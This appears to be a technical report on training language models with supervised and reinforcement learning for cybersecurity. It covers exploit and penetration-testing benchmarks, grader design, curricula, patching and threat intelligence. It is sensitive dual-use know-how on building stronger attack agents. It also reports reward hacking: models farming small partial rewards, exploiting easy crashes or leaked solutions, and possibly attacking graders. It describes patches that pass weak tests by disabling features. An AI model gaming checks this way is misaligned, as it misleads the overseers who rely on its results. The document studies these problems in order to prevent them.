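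Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the Chinese company's latest open models, includes a similar experiment with flaws in real open-source software. Xiaomi first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data that its larger models had produced for programming, professional work, visual design and security. It then trained a copy of the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on about 1,000 security tasks. Each task gave the type and location of a flaw, and the model had to write an input that triggered the flaw. On new tasks of the same kind, the score rose from 5.7% to 31.3% after fine-tuning and to 47.0% after reinforcement learning.

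SFT again contributed more than reinforcement learning (26 points against 16). It probably also made the reinforcement learning practical, because groups in which every attempt fails became much rarer. If all the tasks were equally hard, every attempt would fail in 63% of groups of eight at the 5.7% success rate before SFT, and in 5% at the 31.3% rate after it.

Neither experiment tested reinforcement learning without SFT first. This matters more for the privilege-escalation model, which succeeded in 40.8% of runs even before SFT. It might have learned a good deal from rewards alone, so some of the 38 points credited to SFT may not have required it.

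### An experiment where supervised training did nothing

Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Pentest-R1*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. To make the training data, they split more than 500 published walkthroughs of practice machines into about 14,000 steps. Each step had a command, its output and a thought that might have led to the command. The walkthroughs did not include these thoughts, so a language model generated them.

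They called the first stage offline reinforcement learning. The model proposed the next command in a walkthrough and earned up to 1.0 for matching the expert's command, with smaller rewards for a partial match and the right format. The model's commands weren't run, so an equally effective alternative to the expert's command could earn nothing for accuracy. This stage is therefore closer to imitation than its name suggests. In the second stage, the model worked on InterCode-CTF puzzles in a live environment and earned 1.0 for a flag and 0.1 for each command that ran properly.

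Kong and colleagues tested the result on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, and on Cybench. The table shows how many tasks each version solved at least once in three tries.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| SFT on the walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Offline stage only | 3 | 5 |
| Online stage only | 3 | 4 |
| Offline stage, then online stage | 8 | 6 |

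SFT on the walkthroughs made no difference to either score. Both stages together raised the AutoPenBench score from one task to eight, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.03 if the two results are independent). The rise from three tasks to eight when the online stage follows the offline one is less certain, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five. The gain of three tasks on Cybench could easily be due to chance.

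The type of recording may explain why SFT failed here and worked elsewhere. CTF-Dojo and the privilege-escalation experiment used complete attempts by agents that had to read real output and recover from their own mistakes. Published walkthroughs usually leave out the dead ends, and the reasoning in the ones used here was reconstructed. Models trained on such examples may not learn how to respond when a command fails.

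Kong and colleagues also did not test SFT followed by the online stage, the order used in the other experiments. We therefore can't tell whether their offline stage prepares a model for the online stage better than SFT does.

Their model's Cybench score of 15.0% doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than SFT alone, which reached 10.0% in both CTF-Dojo and *Cyber-Zero* on a model of about the same size. The 15.0% is the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries, while the 10.0% is the average success rate of a single try. The experiments also used different harnesses.

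### Does the method work as well in security as elsewhere?

Xiaomi's experiment also gives some of the most direct evidence on method transfer. Xiaomi used GRPO to train separate copies of the same fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model on four subjects, then tested each copy on new tasks similar to its training tasks.

| Subject | Training tasks (approximate) | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
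|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,000 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 8.3 |
| Security | 1,000 | 31.3 | 47.0 | 15.7 |
| Office and other knowledge work | 1,000 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 8.4 |
| Web design | 2,000 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 8.4 |

Security had the largest gain, even though it had only a third as many training tasks as programming. The odds of success also rose most there, by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 1.4 in programming and 1.5 in knowledge work. (Web design has a quality score, so odds are less meaningful there.)

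This is good evidence that GRPO works about as well on at least one security task as it does on programming. But triggering a known flaw suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a crash is easy to check and there are tens of thousands of documented flaws to practise on. The gain could be much smaller on a task with rarer successes or less reliable checks. The tests are also Xiaomi's own, and each result appears to come from a single training run.

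### How far the gains reached

Models generally did well on new versions of the exercises they had practised. In every run, the privilege-escalation model solved all ten scenarios from the families it had trained on, even though the test used new passwords, programs and file locations. For example, it had practised with 24 Linux programs that can give users root access when misconfigured, and it succeeded with two others.

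Normann and colleagues kept one family of scenarios out of the training. In it, the attacker has permission to use Docker, a system that runs software in isolated containers, and has to use it to take control of the whole machine. The model never solved this scenario after SFT and solved it in 2 of 10 runs after reinforcement learning. In the failed runs, it found that it had access to Docker and usually became root inside a container, but didn't get from there to the machine itself.

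Gemma 4 31B, a general model nearly eight times larger, solved the Docker scenario in all ten runs with no extra training. The small model probably lacked knowledge that the larger one had from pretraining, and practice on other kinds of mistakes did not supply it. This supports the view that security depends on specialist knowledge, but the evidence comes from only one scenario.

In their cryptography experiment, Muzsai and colleagues tested a model further beyond its training tasks, with mixed results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on easy code-breaking puzzles from a program that can generate endless variations on 50 types. Training took about 250 steps and 8,000 attempts. They report that pass@8 on new puzzles rose from 0.35 to 0.88.

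The score before training is doubtful. The paper's tables imply 0.10, which is the untrained model's score on all 50 test puzzles, but the paper describes the trained model's score as a result on the easy puzzles only. The tables may therefore compare puzzles of mixed difficulty before training with easy puzzles after it. The gain is large either way, but reliability remained low, with the trained model solving only 24% of the puzzles in at least five of its eight attempts.

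Part of the improvement had little to do with cryptography. The untrained model often wrote a correct program and then made up an answer without waiting for the program to run. Within about 50 training steps, the share of answers in the correct format rose from about 40% to nearly 80%. The share of attempts that solved the puzzle rose more slowly, from 10% to 30% over the whole run. The study did not include a comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which might have taught the model to wait for the output with less compute.

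Muzsai and colleagues trained three versions, one without hints, one with hints, and one with hints for roughly the first half of its training. They tested all three on two outside sets: 120 puzzles from picoCTF, a contest for school students, and 135 multiple-choice cryptography questions from the AICrypto benchmark.

| Training | New code-breaking puzzles (pass@8) | Gain on picoCTF | Gain on AICrypto |
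|---|---|---|---|
| Without hints | 0.88 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| With hints | 0.90 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Hints, then none | 0.90 | +0.11 | +0.15 |

The three versions did about equally well on the code-breaking puzzles, but their results on the two outside tests were very different. The version behind the headline 0.88 result hardly improved on either. A team that had tested only on new puzzles of the same kind would not have noticed the difference.

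The picoCTF gain may be more impressive than it looks. The agent could not efficiently process the files that came with 95 of the 120 puzzles. If it could solve none of those, the highest possible score was 25/120 = 0.21, and the two better versions reached 0.18. The AICrypto gain is less impressive. Even if every question had eight options and one right answer, eight random guesses would include the right answer 1 − (7/8)⁸ = 66% of the time, but the best version's pass@8 was only 0.19. This suggests that the models mostly failed to give a usable answer, so the test probably measured their ability to handle an unfamiliar format more than their knowledge of cryptography.

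Pentest-R1's training also led to gains beyond the puzzles, on AutoPenBench, whose tasks were not used in its walkthroughs or live practice. That is encouraging evidence of transfer within security, though it rests on seven tasks. The Cybench result is harder to interpret because some Cybench puzzles come from a contest run by Hack The Box, which also supplied some of the training walkthroughs, and Kong and colleagues describe no check for overlap.

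### From triggering flaws to exploiting them

Transfer from making a program crash to taking control of it would be more valuable. Xiaomi regards triggering known flaws as a foundation for exploit development. Its larger models allow a rough check of this transfer, because the security part of their reinforcement learning consisted of triggering flaws, but Xiaomi also tested the finished models on exploits.

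| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro (triggering complex flaws) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws in V8) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
| ExploitGym (writing working exploits) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

Both new models improved on every test. But security tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning, while programming made up 68%. Xiaomi also added training on agent tasks before the reinforcement learning, and a round afterwards in which the models learned from specialised teacher models. The gains on exploits could have come from any of these changes.

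Comparing the two new models is more informative, because their training was similar. Flash has 310 billion parameters and Pro has about a trillion. Flash scored slightly higher than Pro on CyberGym, the test closest to what both had practised, but Pro scored nearly twice as high on ExploitBench and three times as high on ExploitGym. A model can evidently be very good at triggering flaws without being good at exploiting them. As with the Docker scenario, the larger model did better on tasks its security training had not covered.

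There are two reasons to be cautious about the CyberGym scores. First, Xiaomi corrected some of the test environments with the same method it had used for its training tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with those of other developers. Second, CyberGym and the training tasks both draw on OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for finding flaws in open-source software, and Xiaomi doesn't mention removing the flaws used in CyberGym from the training set.

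### Training on code and testing on security

Xiaomi trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on code and another on security tasks, but it reports each copy's scores only in the subject that copy was trained on. Testing the code-trained copy on the security tasks would have shown how much programming practice transfers to security. If the two runs used about the same amount of compute, dividing the code-trained copy's gain on those tasks by the security-trained copy's 15.7-point gain would have given a transfer ratio. Xiaomi has released the starting model, the tasks and the training software, so another team could run the comparison.

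Zhuo and colleagues' results for some untrained models are much weaker evidence. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models specialised in programming, and Qwen3, a newer general family, on the same 323 CTF puzzles. At 32 billion parameters, the programming model scored 23.2% and the general model 22.0%. At 14 billion, the programming model scored 14.9% and the general model 20.1%. Specialising in programming gave no consistent advantage, although the general models' newer pretraining may have hidden one.

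General training can be enough for some security tasks. On the privilege-escalation test, Claude Opus 4.7 solved every run and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 99.2%. General models that fit on a consumer graphics card did worse than the trained one. Gemma 4 31B scored 80.8%, and Qwen3 14B scored 51.7%, although it has more than three times as many parameters as the trained model.

### Whether the training pays for itself

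In the privilege-escalation experiment, Normann and colleagues estimate that training their final model cost $121, not counting the runs they used to choose among designs. A successful attack then cost about 0.2 cents in computing, compared with 17.6 cents for Claude Opus 4.7, so the savings cover the training cost after roughly 700 successes.

The trained model has a smaller cost advantage over DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher model that supplied its training examples. The teacher cost only 0.47 cents per success, so the trained model saves about a quarter of a cent each time and would need around 47,000 successes to recover the $121. The trained model also fails more often. An organisation that can send its data to an outside service would usually do better to use the teacher directly. The small model is more useful to one that can't, because it takes up 8 gigabytes, compared with about 160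 for the teacher, and can run on site on a single graphics card.

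## Building the tasks and the graders

In the open-model experiments, reinforcement learning helped when the model could already solve some of the tasks and the grader rewarded what its designers wanted. Anyone starting a new programme has to create both conditions by choosing where the tasks come from, writing a grader for them and matching their difficulty to the model.

### Where the tasks come from

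*PACEbench* (2025), a framework for testing AI exploitation skills, sorts practical security benchmarks into CTF puzzles, known flaws in real software, and simulated multi-step penetration tests. A training programme can use all three, as well as automatically generated puzzles.

| Source | Number | Realism | Cost | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF puzzles | Hundreds in a large archive | Low: small programs with planted flaws | Low, since the puzzles already exist | High: players publish their solutions |
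| Generated puzzles | Unlimited versions of a few types | Low | Very low per puzzle | Low, but the model may learn the generator's habits |
| Historical flaws | Over 13,000 in one collection | High for finding and triggering memory errors | Moderate: someone must rebuild old software | High: the repairs are public |
| Cyber ranges | A handful | High for attacks on networks | Very high | Low while the range stays private |

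Generated puzzles are useful for teaching a weak model the basics, but they vary less than they appear to. Normann and colleagues' generator could change passwords and file locations endlessly, yet their model still overfitted to the generator's ten families of mistakes.

Historical flaws are the best source for most of the training. The largest collection comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs into open-source programs to find ones that make them fail. It keeps an input that triggers each flaw and checks whether the developers have fixed it. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) gives a total of over 13,000 flaws in more than 1,000 projects, while Xiaomi mentions tens of thousands.

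To turn one of these records into a CyberGym task, Wang and colleagues searched the day's code changes for the one that fixed the flaw, then confirmed that the saved input still crashed the old version but not the new one. A language model rewrote the developers' notes as a task description. The researchers removed duplicates and cases with too little information, which left 1,507 tasks. The median task involves 387,491 lines of code, so a model attempting it has to navigate a large program, as it would in real work.

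CyberGym's main gap is that it has no tasks on logic flaws, such as a website that lets one customer read another's invoices. It covers memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, because sanitizers can detect those. A team that cares about web applications will need another source of tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested CyberGym for contamination by comparing each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones, while GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% and 5.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only 88 flaws were new enough for the Claude test and 142 for the GPT-4.1 test, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. Today's models may also have memorised more of the flaws.

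For most teams, cyber ranges make more sense as a final test than as a regular source of training tasks, because they are slow and expensive to build and run. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a group of 16 runs on it, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and price, would take 246 hours and cost about $2,700. By comparison, CyberGym cost about $2 per attempt with 2025 models. Ranges also leave out parts of a real network, and a model may come to rely on these simplifications. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for analysing the interface between a training environment and the real systems it represents.

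Whatever its source, a target has to behave the same way every time. A known flaw in old software may stop working when a library the program depends on changes. Brumley recommends putting each target in a container, a package with the program and everything it needs to run. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) also fixes the version of every component by date, so that someone who rebuilds the container years later gets the same program. Each of its V8 containers takes up about 80 gigabytes, so a thousand of them could need 80 terabytes, although most programs are much smaller than V8.

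### Which crash deserves the reward

Suppose an image viewer sets aside memory for a palette of 256 colours. Its function read_palette never checks how many colours a file contains, so a file with 300 makes it write past the end of that memory. The model's task is to write a file that triggers this flaw. When a file does, the sanitizer stops the program and reports the type of error, a heap-buffer-overflow, along with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time.

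The simplest grader rewards any file that crashes the viewer. But according to Xiaomi, complex C and C++ projects have dozens of crashes that an input can trigger. Suppose one of 16 attempts triggers the palette flaw, and five others trigger a different, easier bug with an image of zero width. All six earn the same reward, and GRPO gives them the same advantage, so five-sixths of the reinforcement goes to the wrong bug. The easy crash becomes more common with every round of training. Eventually all 16 attempts use it, and the model stops learning from the task.

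CyberGym's grader runs the file on the viewer before and after the developers' patch, and accepts it only if the first version crashes and the second doesn't. This rules out most unrelated crashes, but the patch itself can cause grading errors. If the patch is incomplete, a correct file still crashes the patched version and gets no reward. If the developers changed something else at the same time, that change may stop an unrelated crash, and the grader will then reward the file that caused it.

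These errors occurred in the CyberGym experiments, where Wang and colleagues found 759 submitted inputs that still crashed the patched program. Some had triggered a different flaw, and 18 cases were incomplete patches. The researchers corrected those 18 tasks, but a team that builds thousands of tasks automatically would have to look for such cases itself.

A language model could judge the attempt instead. Xiaomi rejected this option because its judges gave different verdicts on the same input from one run to the next. With GRPO, two attempts in the same group can then get scores of 1 and 0, and training pushes the model towards one and away from the other even though they are identical.

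ExploitGym's results suggest that judges can be much better than this. Wang and colleagues gave two AI agents the full record of each successful attempt and asked whether it had used the intended flaw. One agreed with human experts in all 58 test cases, and the other in 56. Across 313 attempts, the two judges agreed with each other 94% of the time, and people settled the disagreements.

That is good enough for a benchmark, but training is more demanding. In both of its mistakes in the expert comparison, the judge accepted an exploit that used the wrong flaw, and the sample had only 28 such exploits. A model that makes thousands of attempts will find whatever a lenient judge accepts and do more of it. Running an agent as judge also costs far more than comparing two lines of text.

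Xiaomi's own grader compares text, accepting a submission only if its error type and crash location match those in the original sanitizer report. The location is the topmost function in the stack trace that belongs to the project rather than to a general-purpose library. For the viewer, the crash has to be a heap-buffer-overflow in read_palette. The task description comes from the same report, so it gives the model the exact criteria the grader will check.

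The table runs four submissions for the invented bug report through each grader. Verdicts in italics are wrong.

| Submitted file | Any crash | Crash only before the patch | Language-model judge | Sanitizer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 colours: the reported flaw | Accept | Accept | Probably accept | Accept |
| Zero width: another bug, in read_header | *Accept* | Reject | Probably reject | Reject |
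| Negative number of colours: the reported flaw, which the patch fails to block | Accept | *Reject* | Could go either way | Accept |
| Overlong colour name: a separate overflow in read_palette | *Accept* | Reject | Could go either way | *Accept* |

The sanitizer match gives the same verdict every time and ignores the easy crash, but it can still be wrong, as the last row shows. It can't distinguish between two flaws of the same type in one function. It can also reject a correct answer if the same missing check causes a crash in a different function. A team should have experts review a sample of accepted and rejected submissions to estimate how often these errors occur in its own tasks.

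The method also works only for flaws that a sanitizer can detect. Lee and Brumley point out that bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript while it runs, rarely cause a crash. Instead, the compiler produces incorrect code and the program keeps running.

Exploits need a different check, usually a flag, but a model can also capture a flag by exploiting the wrong bug. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in ExploitGym but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them. The other 90 should count as successes if the purpose of training is to produce a capable attacker, but should earn no reward if it is to teach a model to judge how dangerous a particular flaw is.

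### Rewarding discoveries that nobody expected

Xiaomi's task descriptions name the function where the crash must occur. This is fair when the task is to reproduce a known flaw, but it removes the hardest part of finding a new one. On CyberGym, GPT-4.1 triggered 9.4% of the flaws when it had a description and 3.5% when it had only the code. Brumley warns that models trained with such hints no longer have to reason about the whole program.

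For discovery, he proposes an "audit task". The model gets a program and can submit any number of crashing inputs, but it isn't told how many flaws there are, or whether there are any. The grader runs every input, groups those that trigger the same flaw, and adds any new flaw to its list. The score combines recall (the share of the listed flaws that the model found) with precision (the share of its submissions that established a real discovery).

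Suppose a program has four known flaws and a model submits five inputs. Two trigger the same known flaw, one triggers a second known flaw, one triggers a previously unknown flaw, and one triggers nothing. The model has found three distinct flaws and the list of known flaws has grown to five, so recall is 3/5. Precision is also 3/5 if the duplicate counts as wasted. Brumley suggests multiplying the two, though he doesn't give a complete formula, and here the result is 0.36. If the model had submitted another 95 useless inputs, precision would have dropped to 3/100 and the score to 0.018.

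The difficult part is deciding whether two crashes have the same cause. Brumley's grader compares stack traces, as Microsoft and Apple do with the crash reports they receive. But one flaw can produce several different traces, so a model could learn to trigger the same flaw in different ways and be rewarded each time. A security expert has to read a sample of the attempts to check for this.

### From a crash to a hardened target

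Brumley describes difficulty along two axes, the target and what the attacker achieves. Targets range from toy programs through CTF puzzles and ordinary open-source software to hardened software such as V8, and results range from triggering the flaw to running code. He bases this on teaching people, including a student who went from school-level puzzles to winning Pwn2Own, an elite hacking contest, in two years by working on gradually harder problems. Models may not learn the same way, but the two axes are useful for deciding which tasks a collection lacks.

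ExploitBench measures the second axis on V8. Lee and Brumley gave each model the patch for a known flaw and three attempts of up to 300 turns each. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each level at least once.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some access outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
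| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In his talk, Brumley gives much higher rates of code execution, 73% for Mythos Preview and 68% for GPT-5.5. The reason for the difference is unclear.)

These models are no longer the strongest, but their results show what each would need to practise. Kimi K2.6 could trigger flaws but not exploit them, so it would have gained nothing from tasks on escaping the sandbox. GPT-5.5 was ready for such tasks on a few flaws.

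The middle levels also have firm checks. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader writes a random number at a random position, gives the exploit the position and checks that it returns the number. The grader repeats this three times with new values, and the exploit has to pass every time.

This makes it possible to reward partial progress, which seems like an obvious remedy when few attempts succeed. If none of 16 attempts runs code but four gain control of memory inside the sandbox, the model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, because all 16 score the same. With a partial reward, those four score higher.

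The risk is that GRPO magnifies small rewards. Suppose a crash earns 0.01 and control of memory earns 0.02. In a group with 12 of the former and four of the latter, the mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.0043. The advantages are therefore +1.73 and −0.58, exactly what four complete successes and 12 complete failures would give. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a designer can't make a partial reward harmless by making it small. Once the group contains one complete success worth 1, the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 hardly matters. On the hardest tasks, then, the partial rewards decide everything the model learns. (Versions of GRPO that skip the division don't have this problem.)

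Partial rewards should therefore go only to results that an attacker needs, such as reading memory, and not to signs of activity, such as running a valid command. Otherwise, a model may learn to collect the minor rewards, as Muzsai and colleagues' model did on hard puzzles. Normann and colleagues tested each additional reward separately before combining them, because a badly chosen one can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Xiaomi penalises unnecessarily long solutions only on tasks that the model solves often enough, so that the model remains free to explore the difficult ones.

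ExploitBench's scoring would also need to change before being used for training. An agent keeps credit for every capability it has shown, even across separate submissions. That is reasonable in a test of how far a model can get, but a model in training might earn credit for capabilities one by one and never learn to combine them.

### When almost every attempt fails

If 1% of attempts succeed, a group of 16 has an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of containing no success, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Xiaomi's software discards such groups, but only after running the attempts. On average it would take 6.7 groups, or 108 attempts, to get one the model can learn from. If every attempt ran for ExploitGym's full two hours, that would be 215 hours of machine time per useful group.

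A curriculum addresses this by starting with tasks the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as it improves. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. At 10%, 81% do. The easier tasks can use the same software as the harder ones. CyberGym offers each flaw at four levels of help. At the hardest level, the model gets only the code. The easier levels add a description of the flaw, then the stack trace of the crash, and then the patch. ExploitGym can switch standard defences on and off, so a model could practise without them first. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on for the tasks each model had solved without them, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to 21 and Mythos Preview's from 157 to 45.

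Curricula have drawbacks as well. They require measuring how often the model solves each task, and small samples are misleading. Sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 17%, so a task that looks impossible may be nearly ideal for training. Time spent on easy tasks is also wasted if the skill doesn't carry over to harder ones, and a model can learn to depend on hints that it won't have later.

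Demonstrations raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, as supervised fine-tuning did for Xiaomi's small model. But somebody has to solve the tasks first, and ExploitGym has no known exploit for many of its flaws, some of which may be impossible to exploit. The most useful demonstrations are also the least likely to be public. Lee and Brumley released their other transcripts but withheld Mythos Preview's, partly because of a confidentiality agreement and partly because they contain unpublished working exploits. Models also still need practice. Normann and colleagues note that a model trained only on a teacher's attempts is unprepared for situations the teacher never got into, including those that follow from the model's own mistakes.

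Larger groups are the simplest remedy but the least efficient. At a 1% success rate, 47% of groups of 64 contain a success, as do 92% of groups of 256. A larger group therefore makes a particular task more likely to contribute to the next update, but each success still takes 100 attempts on average, and the extra attempts could have gone to other tasks. Larger groups are worthwhile mainly for important tasks that the model has solved at least once.

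Easier versions of the same task are a sensible first step, because nobody has to solve the task to create them. Demonstrations can then help where the model never succeeds at even the easiest version.

### What to keep out of training

A team can only find out what the model has learned by testing it on tasks it has never practised on. Setting aside a random 10% or so, the usual method, is too lenient here because about 38% of CyberGym's tasks come from ten projects. The model would train on dozens of flaws in a project such as FFmpeg, a video-processing program, and then be tested on more flaws in the same code. It could do well because it had learned FFmpeg's file formats.

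Splitting by project fixes this. All the flaws in a project go into either the training set or the test set. Projects that share code go into the same set, as do all versions of a single task, with and without hints or defences.

A split by flaw type tests whether the skill extends to kinds of mistakes the model has not practised exploiting. In ExploitBench, several public models gained some control of memory through type-confusion flaws (where the program treats one kind of data as another) in WebAssembly, a format for fast programs in the browser. None did so through flaws in the just-in-time compiler. An average over both types would hide this difference.

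Splitting flaws by disclosure date helps prevent a model from scoring well by recalling them, but recent flaws are scarce. With 142 tasks and scores around 50%, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gain of less than about 12 points could easily be due to chance. Three test sets, one for each split, are more practical than a single set of flaws that are new in every respect, because so few flaws would qualify.

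Public benchmarks can overlap with the training data in less obvious ways. Most of ExploitGym's 520 tasks on ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, so training on CyberGym also makes part of ExploitGym unreliable as a test. ExploitBench has no held-out set.

The harness should vary as well. Xiaomi trained its model on programming tasks with four simple harnesses, and the model's average score on three unfamiliar ones rose from about 50% to 66%. Nobody has shown the same for security tasks, but keeping one harness out of training to use for testing takes little effort.

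### Signs of a faulty environment

A faulty task does more damage in training than in a test, because the model repeats whatever earns the reward. Several signs are worth checking for before and during training:

- The known solution fails, or works on one run and not on the next. For its programming tasks, Xiaomi requires the same result in eight repeated runs.
- An empty or random submission earns a reward.
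- No model ever succeeds, even with many attempts. In Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym experiments, all the models together solved 239 of the 898 tasks. The others may be very hard, or impossible.
- Nearly all the successful attempts submit the same input, or succeed without examining the program. The model has probably found an easy crash or a leaked answer. Xiaomi found that preparing a programming task could leave behind files that revealed the solution. (Agents may also attack the grader itself.)
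- The task description doesn't match the flaw. Xiaomi complains that some of CyberGym's descriptions are too broad or simply wrong. When CyberGym's creators checked 300 by hand, 96% were good enough.
- Failures come in bursts. During one of Xiaomi's training runs, the cluster that hosted the security tasks crashed. Attempts that end this way should be left out, because a score of zero would punish the model for a hardware fault.
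- The training score rises while the score on held-out projects stays flat.

These checks also apply to environments that a team buys. Bugcrowd (2026) claims in a press release that its platform has "hundreds of thousands of training environments", all built from real flaws in open-source software. Brumley, who works for the company, says it supplies some customers with up to 10,000 a month. Bugcrowd looks for new flaws itself, which would reduce contamination. But it offers no evidence for the total number of environments, which is many times the number of flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found by 2025. One flaw can yield separate tasks for finding, exploiting and patching it, so there may be far fewer distinct flaws than environments.

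A buyer should ask for that number, the number of projects, the share of tasks with a known solution, and any overlap with public benchmarks. It would also help to know whether competitors are training on the same tasks. The number of tasks may matter less than the advertising suggests, since Xiaomi's small model gained 15.7 points from about 1,000 security tasks. A buyer would learn more from a trial batch of a few hundred tasks, with experts reading a sample of the attempts, than from the size of the catalogue.

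## Training for defence

An attacking agent succeeds if it achieves one specific result, such as causing a crash or capturing a flag. A defending agent has to stop the attack without disrupting legitimate activity, so its grader must check both. If the check for disruption is missing or weak, the agent can earn full marks by removing a feature, raising an alarm about everything or switching off the network.

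### Patching

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 40 flaws in 25 real systems. Each flaw had earned its reporter between $10 and $30,485. One was in Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. Lunary's code did not check whether users had the right to delete a project, so one customer could delete another's work.

In the patching task, the agent gets a description of the flaw and edits the code. The grader restarts the patched program, tests ordinary functions such as logging in, registering and managing projects, and then launches a known attack. The patch succeeds if the tests pass and the attack fails. One successful patch for Lunary just added a condition to the delete command, requiring the project to belong to the user's organisation.

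The grader is only as good as its tests and its attack. Suppose that the tests cover only logging in and registering, and that Lunary's rename command has the same mistake as its delete command. All four of these invented patches would pass:

| Patch | Is it a good fix? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Require the project to belong to the user's organisation, for both commands | Yes | – |
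| Switch off project deletion | No, customers lose a feature | A test in which an owner deletes a project |
| Block the account that the known attack uses | No, any other account still works | The same attack from a second account |
| Add the missing check to the delete command only | Partly, the rename command is still open | An attack on the rename command |

GRPO would give all four the same advantage. Switching off deletion takes the least thought, so it would probably turn up most often among the successful attempts and become more common as training went on. (Zhang and colleagues' real tests include the management of projects, so they would probably catch it.)

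Testing each patch against more attacks would improve training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch deserves more confidence if it withstands many exploits, but they used one per flaw because writing more takes a lot of work. A training programme could have a second agent attack every patch that passes the quicker checks. It would also benefit from more tests of whether the patched software still behaves normally. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) criticise existing patching benchmarks for having too few of these tests and covering too few types of flaw.

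Early results suggested that models were better at patching than at exploiting. The BountyBench scores, from 2025, allow each agent up to three attempts:

| Agent | Patching | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 90% | 47.5% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 90% | 32.5% |
| Claude Code | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Five agents with a simpler harness | 35–60% | 37.5–67.5% |

Codex CLI and Claude Code are commercial programming agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap appeared only in these two agents. Codex CLI and one of the five simpler agents both used o3, which scored at least 30 percentage points higher on patching in Codex CLI, a harness designed for programming. This fits the prediction that programming skill carries over to patching more than to exploitation, but a team could also mistake the effect of a better harness for that of better training. The 90% figure may also be too high,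 because each patch was tested against only one attack.

Finding a flaw was harder for the agents than patching it. When they were not told about the flaw, the best agent succeeded on only 12.5% of the tasks.

Other tests gave much lower patching scores. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed 22.3% as the best patching result on SEC-bench, compared with 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary bug fixes. Security patches may be much harder than other repairs, but the tests differ in many ways, and models may have seen more of SWE-bench's problems in training. The SEC-bench figure is probably far out of date, since the same list gives 28.9% as the best result on CyberGym, where GPT-5.5 later scored 81.8%.

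### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they use. Much of an analyst's work is turning prose into standard codes that software can read. An analyst who reads about a new flaw assigns it a code from CWE, a catalogue of types of weakness, and a severity between 0 and 10 under a scoring system called CVSS. The analyst also matches descriptions of an intruder's behaviour to codes in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. A program can grade these answers because they are codes or numbers.

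In *Minerva*, Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) collected 32,000 examples of 16 such tasks from public databases and used them to train four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models using GRPO, with eight attempts per question. The reward depended on the type of answer.

| Type of answer | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single code | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | – |
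| An ATT&CK technique | 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if only the sub-technique is wrong or missing | T1059 instead of T1059.003 earns 0.5 |
| A set of codes | 2 × correct codes ÷ (codes submitted + codes in the true answer) | Two of three true codes plus two wrong ones earn 4/7 = 0.57 |
| A severity rating | 1 − (difference between the scores ÷ 10) | 6.8 instead of 7.8 earns 0.9 |

The scoring rule for sets discourages guessing. ATT&CK lists 44 countermeasures, and a model that submitted all of them when only three were right would score 6/47, or about 0.13.

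The severity rule is more lenient. The model submits eight judgements, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the system, and a formula turns them into a score. The grader compares only the scores, so a model can get some judgements wrong and still earn full marks if the score is correct. A model that always submitted judgements giving a score of 5 would never earn less than 0.5.

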